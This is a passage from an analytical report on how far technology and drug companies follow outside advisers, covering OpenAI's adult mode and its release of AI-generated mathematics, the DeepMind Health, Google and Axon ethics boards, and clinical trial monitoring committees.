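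Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw no reason to risk OpenAI's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Altman had expected adult mode to bring in money, so the investors' doubts undercut one of the main reasons for building it. Axios thought OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz told the outlet that this was no time to "spook potential investors".

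Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One person who reportedly left the company over the plans told the Financial Times that AI should not replace friends or family. Staff can put more pressure on a company than outside advisers, because the company needs them to build the product. Still, OpenAI had continued working on adult mode despite internal unease since October.

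The technical problems could have delayed the launch even if everyone had wanted it. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and found that training difficult to reverse. When engineers used datasets containing sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Errors in the age checks added to these problems. Together they explain the missed dates well, but they explain the indefinite hold less fully, because OpenAI could have kept working on them if it still badly wanted the product.

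OpenAI shelved adult mode in the same week that it shut down Sora, its video app, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Executives called such projects "side quests" and wanted to concentrate on ChatGPT and coding tools. There is no report that the council objected to Sora or to shopping, so OpenAI was evidently willing to give up consumer products without being told that they were harmful. Adult mode had less commercial promise than either and carried more risk, so it was an obvious candidate to cut as well.

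OpenAI's explanations also changed during March. Early in the month it mainly cited other priorities, although it acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a part. By late March it was citing the need to study emotional attachments, which was close to the council's first worry. The company may have begun to take that worry more seriously, but it also had reason to prefer this explanation, because pausing for research sounds better than admitting that investors disliked the product and engineers couldn't get it to work.

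### What leverage did the council have?

The council had little formal leverage because it had no veto and no announced right to publish its advice. The January meeting also came late, after Altman had publicly promised adult mode, so following the advice meant going back on that promise. If OpenAI had kept to its original schedule, adult mode would have been available for weeks by then. Members may have raised concerns earlier, since OpenAI said in January that it was going ahead despite their concerns, but no published account describes an earlier discussion.

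The council members agreed with each other. If they had been split, OpenAI could have sided with those who supported its plan.

The warning became riskier to ignore once the press reported it. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the main risks to its business in an investor document the week it shelved adult mode, according to The Next Web. If someone had died after becoming attached to an erotic chatbot, the family's lawyers could have argued that OpenAI's own experts had unanimously warned of the danger. Investors worried about the company's reputation could see that risk too, although none is reported to have mentioned the council.

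The publicity cannot explain the early March postponement, which came before the Journal's report, but it could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode later that month. Advisers can't count on publicity for influence, because someone has to be willing to talk to a reporter, and a company may tell its advisers less after a leak.

### How much credit does the council deserve?

OpenAI delayed the launch indefinitely, which is a 3 on the scale for the size of a change. It would become a 4 if the company formally abandoned the project. The only evidence that the council caused the delay is the timing. People familiar with the January meeting described what the advisers said, but not how it affected the decision in March.

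The council plausibly deserves substantial credit. Its members objected directly to the company before the decision, and OpenAI later paused to study one of the harms they had warned about. Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT* quotes an Ars Technica article saying that, according to insiders, OpenAI also considered abandoning the plan entirely "as advisors warned" of unhealthy attachments. If "as" means "because", this is the closest thing to a direct link, but it could equally mean "while". The council may also have had an indirect effect by giving worried employees an expert opinion to cite.

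One reason to doubt that the council stopped adult mode is that OpenAI kept building it after receiving the advice, and still intended to launch it two months after the meeting. The council's arguments were also not new to the company. The investor Mark Cuban had warned in October that no parent would trust the age barrier (Fortune, 2025), and employees had already identified the risk of dependence. Without the council, OpenAI would still have had unhappy investors, a model that produced illegal scenarios and an age check that let children through.

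The case against the council's influence better explains why OpenAI gave up on a spring launch. The council more plausibly influenced OpenAI's position that research must come first, though the company has not credited it with that. OpenAI had credited the council over trusted contact in February, but its published comments on shelving adult mode a month later did not mention the council. That omission is weak evidence that the council had no influence, because a company facing lawsuits over suicides has good reason not to draw attention to a warning it had at first decided to override.

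## Did OpenAI follow mathematicians' advice on releasing AI results?

In September 2026, OpenAI sought outside advice on how to publish hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased AI model had produced. A group of mathematicians published its recommendations on 29 September, and OpenAI released the results a week later. OpenAI partly followed most of the recommendations about documentation. It did not accept the group's most demanding request, to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

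In this case, OpenAI released a model's outputs, not a product. A flawed proof is unlikely to hurt anyone, and OpenAI can correct or withdraw one after publishing it. The mathematicians were mainly worried about their own field, where researchers expect authors to understand their proofs, check them and answer questions about them. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a warning that a product is dangerous. But the advice and the release are both public, so anyone can compare them item by item.

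### An independent group instead of a company board

On 21 September OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace had surprised the company's mathematicians, who had been discussing how to tell the rest of the field.

Many mathematicians were already unhappy with AI companies. Ten days earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration that using famous open problems to benchmark AI damages the subject, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Hairer (2026)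 writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to that statement led to the advisory group.

OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and organised independently. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, explained to The Harvard Crimson that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI". According to the group's website, the mathematicians made this choice "in agreement with OpenAI" and then invited others to join.

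The resulting Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. Members accept no payment for the work and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They promised to publish their recommendations.

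Members also signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from what Hairer calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Those requirements could still prevent a member from repeating something they learned about the model. But the group controls its own website, so it can publish a disagreement with OpenAI itself, whereas the well-being council's disagreement came out through a newspaper leak.

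The one limit OpenAI set was that the group would not advise on how to pace the company's internal progress in mathematics. The group's mandate therefore began only once a model had produced results, which excluded the earlier and more consequential choice of whether to set the model to work on famous problems. The group commented on that choice anyway, and because it publishes its own advice, OpenAI could not keep the comment out of the discussion.

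### Why join, if the company can ignore the advice?

Hairer acknowledged that AI companies could ignore the group, and thought it naive to believe they wouldn't try to spin its statements for publicity.

He joined partly because companies had been releasing important results on their own websites with poor scholarship and little effort at presentation. He argued that if mathematicians refused to explain how to do better, they could hardly complain afterwards, and OpenAI could portray them as out of touch. He had also signed the *Severe Misalignment* statement, which called on AI companies to help address the problems, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to one.

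Most of these reasons hold even if companies don't follow the advice, because publishing it can still keep mathematicians in a position to criticise the companies later.

Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that advising companies was useful. He wrote that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested in doing so. He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves and work out what the new tools mean for them.

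Buzzi has a point about expertise, since OpenAI already employed mathematicians, who presumably knew that papers should cite earlier work. But an independent group can say publicly that OpenAI has fallen short more easily than an employee can, so its main contribution may be to set a public standard rather than to tell OpenAI anything new. The risk is that OpenAI gains credibility from consulting the group while following only the easier parts of its advice.

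### The recommendations and the release

The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, meaning that they had more support than the alternatives but not necessarily a majority.

The members first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. But they expected companies to continue, so they also explained how to release any results. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way. The more detailed recommendations cover proofs that nobody yet understands. For these, the company should search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even ones the model rediscovered independently. It should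 also have a model rewrite each proof as a readable paper in the conventional style.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, each covering a problem or a set of related results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice and public recommendations. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release and counted its contents in *On mass-produced math*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), another outside guide, lists many of the papers and quotes OpenAI's description of the repository.

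| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Defended such testing as important | Not met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own repository on GitHub, with procedures for revisions and citations | Partly met |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | Not met |
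| Publish the prompts for each result | Published prompts for ten results | Partly met |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries | Partly met |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimated computing use, with an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Formalised the main results of about 42% of the manuscripts and promised more | Partly met |
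| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems | Partly met |
| Fund human understanding, with existing non-profit institutions choosing what to support | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow | Partly met |

OpenAI followed the advice rated "partly met" to very different degrees. There were only ten reasoning summaries for 372 families, less than 3%, while the formal proofs took a great deal of work.

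OpenAI's choice of repository nearly met the group's guidelines. It put the papers on GitHub, a website that programmers use to share files and track changes, so readers can see when OpenAI revises a paper. But OpenAI owns the repository and decides what stays in it. The company seems to have accepted that this fell short, since it said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet the guidelines.

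OpenAI could easily have named the model. Outsiders still could not have run it, but they could have told whether later results came from the same system.

Publishing more prompts looks almost as easy. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most of the results each came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. If so, a few hundred prompts would have covered most of the release. Perhaps the prompts were nearly identical and ten were enough to illustrate the method, but publishing them all would have let readers check whether that was true.

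Leech and colleagues also object to OpenAI calling its ten summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. But the group had asked only for a summarised chain of thought, so the summaries were acceptable in form, although there were very few of them.

#### Formal proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. On a generous reading, OpenAI met this recommendation, because the group accepted that some formalisation would take too long and asked companies in that case to state clearly how far they had got. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

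The total was 719 because OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error undermined, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A complete formal check would have caught the sign error before publication. But the group also wanted significant results released as soon as possible, and waiting for Lean proofs of everything would have delayed them.

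#### Failures and costs

The number of attempted problems gives a much better idea of what the model could do. If each family counts as one problem, OpenAI had something to publish on

$$\frac{372}{4000} \approx 9\%$$

of the problems it tried. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, or about 234 problems, which lowers the rate for complete solutions to about 6%. Leech and colleagues found the release extremely impressive, but noted that OpenAI had previously announced a success rate of 45%. The two figures may come from sets of problems of different difficulty. This is why the group wanted companies to explain how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones had defeated the model, which a bare total of 4,000 can't tell anyone.

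Failed attempts also add to the cost of each published family. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts per published family, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The cost may also vary widely between families. OpenAI said its standard procedure did not produce one of the most important results, about the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more computing.

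### Criticism and welcome

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants human understanding to remain central to the subject, accused OpenAI of ignoring the main premise of the advisory group's position. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accuses OpenAI of using the advisory group to make the release look legitimate.

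The association was right that OpenAI had not accepted the group's opening request. OpenAI argued that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working towards releasing this model responsibly. It may have kept producing results after receiving the request, because its total rose from "more than 100" problems on 21 September to 372 two weeks later. But the later figure includes partial solutions, so some of the increase may come from counting differently.

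The group's advice gives less support to criticism of the release itself. AGMAI's first principle was that companies with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible, so keeping the manuscripts private would have gone against it. The members also allowed for many results appearing at once and asked for an overview document in that case. OpenAI's repository contains an overview that catalogues the results.

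When critics complained that OpenAI had departed from the guidelines, the company replied that it takes them seriously but is not bound by them. The advisory group had never claimed that the guidelines were binding, and its members state on their website that they have no decision-making power at any AI company and that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why it followed some recommendations and not others, and in its release post it gave a reason only for continuing to test internal models.

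Other mathematicians were more enthusiastic, at least about the results. Frank Calegari described the zeta function paper as "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Leech and colleagues wondered whether the day of the release was the biggest in the history of mathematics. The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

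Wood had complained in September that AI systems plagiarise and explain ideas badly, and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for their output, but she also thought some of that output could advance mathematics. A mathematician with that view could be delighted by the zeta function result but dislike how OpenAI published it and want to see the other 362 prompts.

### OpenAI's second attempt

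OpenAI changed its procedure within three weeks. On 26 October it announced new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each of the three discoveries.

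This goes further than the promise of workshops on 6 October, because OpenAI arranged for people to work through the results as part of the release. The experts also advised on the form of publication while OpenAI could still change it. The company attributes the new approach to feedback from academic communities. It may have had the advisory group partly in mind, but it was also responding to several weeks of public complaints, and it does not distinguish the group's advice from those complaints.

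The new procedure fits some of the group's principles better than others. The group wanted AI companies to take responsibility for ensuring that people come to understand the results, and recruiting shepherds is a practical first step. But it also wanted mathematicians to develop that understanding themselves, without direction from the companies. If OpenAI chooses the shepherds, it has some influence over who explains its results, even if it leaves the explaining to them.

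OpenAI now calls such manuscripts "raw research data", a fairly honest label for a proof that no human yet understands. The label could also become an excuse for publishing poorly written papers, which the group had tried to prevent by insisting that companies improve the exposition as far as their models allow.

### How much did the advice change?

The 6 October release rates 2 on the scale for size of change, because the advice probably affected details of how OpenAI presented the results. The evidence comes from the decision-maker, OpenAI, which said it had drawn on the recommendations but did not say which parts of the release it would have done differently without them.

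OpenAI would probably have published some parts anyway, such as the formal proofs, which are the quickest way to convince sceptical mathematicians. It might also have reported the number of attempts, since it had announced a success rate before. The ten reasoning summaries and the estimates of computing use look more like responses to the group, which had asked for both a week earlier. This is only an inference from the timing and the close match between request and response.

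The advice may also have affected the release date. On 21 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved many problems. It asked the group how to coordinate the release of the results, and published them two weeks later. If OpenAI had been ready to publish in September but waited for the recommendations, the delay would rate 3. But OpenAI has not said it did, and it may have needed the time to prepare hundreds of manuscripts.

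The request to stop testing internal models had no visible effect. It was also by far the hardest for OpenAI to accept, because the company uses these tests to develop its models and wants to sell those models to scientists. Publishing ten summaries takes very little effort by comparison. This resembles what happened with ChatGPT's parental controls, where experts helped with details of something OpenAI had already decided to do.

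### What outsiders could check

Because the advice was public, critics did not have to rely on OpenAI's description of it. OpenAI mentioned in its release post that it had consulted the group, which might have led readers to assume that the mathematicians approved. Within a day, the Association for Human Mathematics pointed out that the mathematicians had asked for the testing to stop. By 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted the prompts, summaries and formal proofs, so within a week of the release anyone could see roughly which recommendations OpenAI had followed. By contrast, the public did not hear about the well-being council's objection to adult mode until two months after the council raised it.

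The recommendations were specific, which made it easier to check whether OpenAI had followed them. Anyone can check whether a company has named its model or how many prompts it has published. If the mathematicians had only asked OpenAI to "be transparent", the company and its critics could each have claimed to be right.

Other recommendations take far longer to check. Specialists in dozens of fields have to read 722 manuscripts to find out whether they credit the right earlier papers. OpenAI promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests it saw room for improvement, but nobody could have measured the problem in a week. Checking the mathematics takes time too. One October paper gave a faster method for multiplying large matrices, and outside researchers had re-proved the result by late November, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent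 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Publication also did not require OpenAI to answer each recommendation, as a duty to respond would have. Outsiders can see that the company did not name the model, but they don't know whether it had a reason.

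## What did AI ethics boards achieve between 2016 and 2022?

Three technology companies set up outside ethics boards between 2016 and 2019, and two of the boards influenced products. Reviewers at DeepMind Health, which built software for British hospitals, got parts of an app redesigned. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept face recognition off its cameras for about six years after its board advised against it. Google cancelled its council before the first meeting. None of the three had binding power or could stop its company from later closing or bypassing it.

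### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, announced its health unit and the unit's Independent Review Panel on the same day in February 2016. Research Professional News describes the panel as a response to concerns about patient data, but the press criticism that led DeepMind to replace its data agreement began only in April.

The most contentious decision had already been made in late 2015, when the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test an app called Streams. The app alerted doctors and nurses to patients who might be developing acute kidney injury. It used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula, not AI, though DeepMind hoped to add AI later.

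DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman picked the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, who elected the former MP Julian Huppert as chair. The panel's first annual report (2017) described "almost unfettered access" to the company's work. Members signed no non-disclosure agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and set their own agenda. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. OpenAI has announced no comparable freedoms for its well-being council.

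The reviewers were unpaid but had a budget of £50,000. They spent £59,315, and DeepMind covered the excess. They used the money to hire a lawyer, who read the unredacted contracts, and a security firm, which inspected the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten of them minor. Even so, Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

DeepMind's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) responded to the report point by point. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) examined what had changed.

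| What the panel or its consultants raised in 2017 | What DeepMind had done by June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Staff need a warning when the app loses its signal | Developed an alert |
| The "Will you see this person" button needs more work | Replaced its yes/no answer with three options |
| Staff need to filter and sort patients | Changed some of the filters |
| DeepMind should publish all future public-sector contracts | Published one more agreement, with the hospital trust in Yeovil |
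| The public needs to hear more about the link with Google | Held events and set up a user group, but left what the panel called a "very notable gap" on Google |
| Phones and tablets might spread infection | Told hospitals' infection teams and said the matter was theirs |
| Managers or lawyers might use the app's records against staff | Said the app was not designed for managing performance, and that its logs were available for legal cases |

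The changes to the app rate 2 for size. The evidence is unusually good, because consultants asked for specific features in one report and checked for them in the next. The panel deserves less credit for the publication of the Yeovil contract, because DeepMind had already published three other contracts when it promised to continue and might well have published this one anyway.

The reviewers' terms also changed. They had found unpaid work unsustainable, and DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. At DeepMind's request, they agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind also kept the final say over new appointments. These terms made the panel a little less free, though they did not allow DeepMind to block a report.

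In their 2018 report, DeepMind Health's independent reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told the health unit to break a promise. They wanted DeepMind to find ways to make its public commitments reliable even where the law did not enforce them. King (2018) replied in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company would clarify the "binding legal frameworks" behind its hospital partnerships. This did not address the reviewers' concern about promises that weren't legally binding.

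Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, without mentioning the panel. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that DeepMind separately confirmed it would scrap the panel in its existing form, because a body so focused on the UK was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. DeepMind could have addressed this by recruiting reviewers from other countries, so it hardly justified having no panel. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its NHS contracts.

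The hospitals had more power over the transfer than the reviewers did, because Google needed them to sign new contracts. Five trusts signed in 2019 and one, Yeovil, opted out, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. Walker (2019) had said in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. It was due to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

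The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Two other appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that built autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of employees had protested against Google supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging, MIT Technology Review noted. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees called for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Nearly 2,500 eventually signed the petition. One invited member also dropped out within a week, Time reported.

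Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". By closing it, the company avoided choosing between its employees and James, but also lost the other members' advice.

One of those members thought the loss was serious. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, writes that members would have spent a whole day at the first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. She had asked Google's staff what they expected from her and concluded that they had assembled the forceful, varied group they wanted. Although she never expected the council to control the company, she argued that everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf critics had attacked the council.

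Other experts doubted that it would have made much difference. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the course of research or products. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position". Raicu is probably right about products in general, but a draft policy is much easier to change than a product, so that first meeting might have been the council's best chance to have an effect.

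The council rates 0 because it never gave advice. Google's employees had far more effect. They had pushed the company to retreat from a military contract the year before, and this time their pressure led Google to dissolve the council within days, although they had only asked for the removal of one member.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted much longer. Axon set it up in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By 2019 it had 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon chose the first members, who helped choose the rest. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined, some because of the confidentiality terms.

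Members of Axon's AI ethics board received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended, and engineers answered detailed written questions. The board reported that Axon had never refused it information. After members once heard about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it, Axon began scheduling meetings around its development timetable. Employees could also take ethical concerns to a designated board member.

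A confidentiality agreement let members of Axon's ethics board discuss a product only after Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before making it public, members had to keep what they knew secret. In 2019, members wrote that they appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but they didn't name any that it had abandoned.

Face recognition was the exception. In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify using on body cameras, especially given its higher error rates for women and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. Smith made a narrower commitment, saying in a statement quoted by Complex that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". Axon would continue its research and did not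 rule out adding the technology later, according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*.

This rates 3 (a launch delayed or restricted), and the decision-maker documented the link, because Smith described the decision as "consistent with the board's recommendation". It is less certain how much the board changed. Axon had told members that nobody at the company was putting face matching into a product, so it had no imminent launch to cancel. It also faced pressure from elsewhere. Some cities were banning face recognition, and a coalition of civil rights groups had urged the board to oppose real-time use of the technology as early as April 2018, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy organisation in the coalition.

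But police agencies wanted the technology, as Smith later acknowledged. A company with willing customers might have said nothing and waited for the software to improve. The board probably had more effect on Axon's decision to make a public promise than on what the company sold in 2019.

Members later named another success, saying that Axon had withdrawn a software tool that collected data from social media sites. If Axon gave up the tool permanently, that is a change of size 4, but the only evidence is the members' own report.

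### The Taser drones

Smith had promoted drones as a defence against school shootings since at least 2019, when he described the idea in a book, according to Fortune (2022). The board spent more than a year considering a Taser-armed drone, but never as a response to mass shootings, The Markup (2023) reported. Axon had proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun.

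In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, members also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began a public report. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it intended to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, supported by live-streaming surveillance cameras.

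Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they say they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement and that Axon broke its commitment to consult them. They had warned for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, which the new plan depended on. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Many felt that Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of the recent shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

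Smith rejected that accusation. He believed the drones could save lives and wanted the public debate about school safety to include them, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He compared the drones to sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire until help arrives. Smith admitted that Axon had moved quickly after Uvalde, but called the resignations "unfortunate" because the company had not yet heard the members' questions directly, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*.

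Both accounts could be true, since Axon could have sincerely meant the announcement to start a debate and still bypassed the board it had promised to consult first. Smith's complaint that Axon hadn't heard the board's questions is harder to accept, because the board had just spent a year on the drone. The complaint would be fairer if he meant questions about the school version, but Axon could have heard those by asking the board before the announcement.

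The bypass seems to have mattered to members in its own right. Only eight had voted against the pilot, yet nine resigned, so at least one of those who left had not voted against it. That person may have accepted a cautious trial but objected when the company announced something much bigger without asking.

According to The Hill, Axon paused the project three days after the announcement, which would be 5 June, the day before the members published their statement. Smith commented on the resignations as well as the pause, so he may have known about the resignations in advance. But Axon was also facing wider public alarm about armed drones in schools, and Smith said the company needed to find out whether it could address the public's concerns.

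The pause rates 3, and its timing is the main evidence that the resignations contributed to it. The 8 to 4 vote rates only 1. Axon consulted the board about a limited pilot and then announced a far more ambitious plan.

### What Axon did next

By September 2023, Axon had bought a company that made drones for the military, The Markup reported. The resignations had therefore not deterred Axon from the wider drone business, though the purchase doesn't show that the pause on the Taser drone had failed.

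Three or four members stayed on the board. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the membership before the resignations as 13, while other accounts give it as 12. Smith said Axon would continue to seek "diverse perspectives". The company also had a Community Advisory Coalition, in which community leaders discuss its products. The departing members said Axon had created the coalition because they insisted that Axon's ultimate customer should be the public, not the police. The coalition may be one of the board's more durable achievements, although it is also an advisory body.

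The restriction on face recognition lasted until December 2025, when Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused because the technology "was not ready for responsible use" and was now resuming its evaluation. On 3 December, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with up to 50 officers. The force described itself as the first in the world to test Axon's face recognition cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025).

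The cameras were set to detect 7,065 people, 6,341 on one list and 724 with serious criminal warrants on another. Officers would not learn of a match while on patrol. According to Police1, staff at the station would check the results for accuracy afterwards, and Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch.

The trial does not clearly break the 2019 promise, which covered only commercial products and only "at this time". The board had said it would reconsider face recognition if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups, and a trial is one way to test this. But the board had wanted open, democratic debate before any jurisdiction adopted the technology. It had also expected to review the question itself, but most of its members had left three years before the trial.

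### When does resigning work?

Respected advisers give a company credibility, which it can lose when they leave. The loss was especially damaging for Axon because nine people left together, which made it hard to dismiss them as one or two malcontents. Their complaint was also easy for the public to understand, and other people were already objecting to the same plan. Pausing was relatively easy for Axon because it had only announced the drones and had no finished product to withdraw or customers to disappoint.

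The members could also explain publicly why they resigned. The confidentiality terms described in 2019 let them discuss a product once Axon had made it public. If those terms still applied, Smith's announcement freed them to reveal the 8 to 4 vote. If Axon had quietly started the pilot instead, they might have had to resign without saying much about why.

Advisers gain little influence by threatening to resign if the company is content to see them go or is about to disband the board. Google and DeepMind closed their own advisory bodies, as have some social media companies.

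Board members can resign only once. Until they do, the company has to consider that it might lose them over this decision or a later one. After they resign, the company has already received the bad publicity, and they can no longer threaten to leave. A credible private threat to resign might achieve as much while keeping them on the board, but if the company ignores it, they have to leave or lose credibility.

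Suppose an ethics board could cut the chance of a harmful launch by 40 percentage points by resigning, or cut the chance of each of five later, equally harmful launches by 10 points by staying. Staying would prevent an expected 0.5 launches and resigning 0.4. But if the company has stopped listening, and staying would cut each later chance by only 2 points, staying would prevent just 0.1 and resigning is clearly better. Former members of Axon's ethics board reasoned in roughly this way. They stayed when the company rejected their advice earlier, and left once they concluded that it had "fundamentally failed to embrace" their values.

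The members who left Axon's ethics board gave up their fees and what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning, which had let them warn legislators and the public. They also left just as work on their public report on the drones was getting under way. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, a former chair of the board could only voice his concern to a reporter, according to Sentinel Colorado.

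## When do drug companies and regulators follow outside advisers?

Drug companies have strong reasons to follow a data monitoring committee, the independent experts who watch over a clinical trial. The committee knows things about the drug that the company does not, and regulators can later ask for the committee's records. In December 2006, Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion in a drug but gave it up about a day after such a committee recommended stopping the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale, usually agrees with its own outside advisers, but it overrules them much more often when they vote against a drug than when they vote for one.

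### How a data monitoring committee works

An outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed these committees in 1967. Someone had to check the results during a trial in case the treatment was harming patients, but the group did not expect the trial's designers to judge early results objectively. Government-funded trials were the first to use the committees, and drug companies used them more often from the 1990s.

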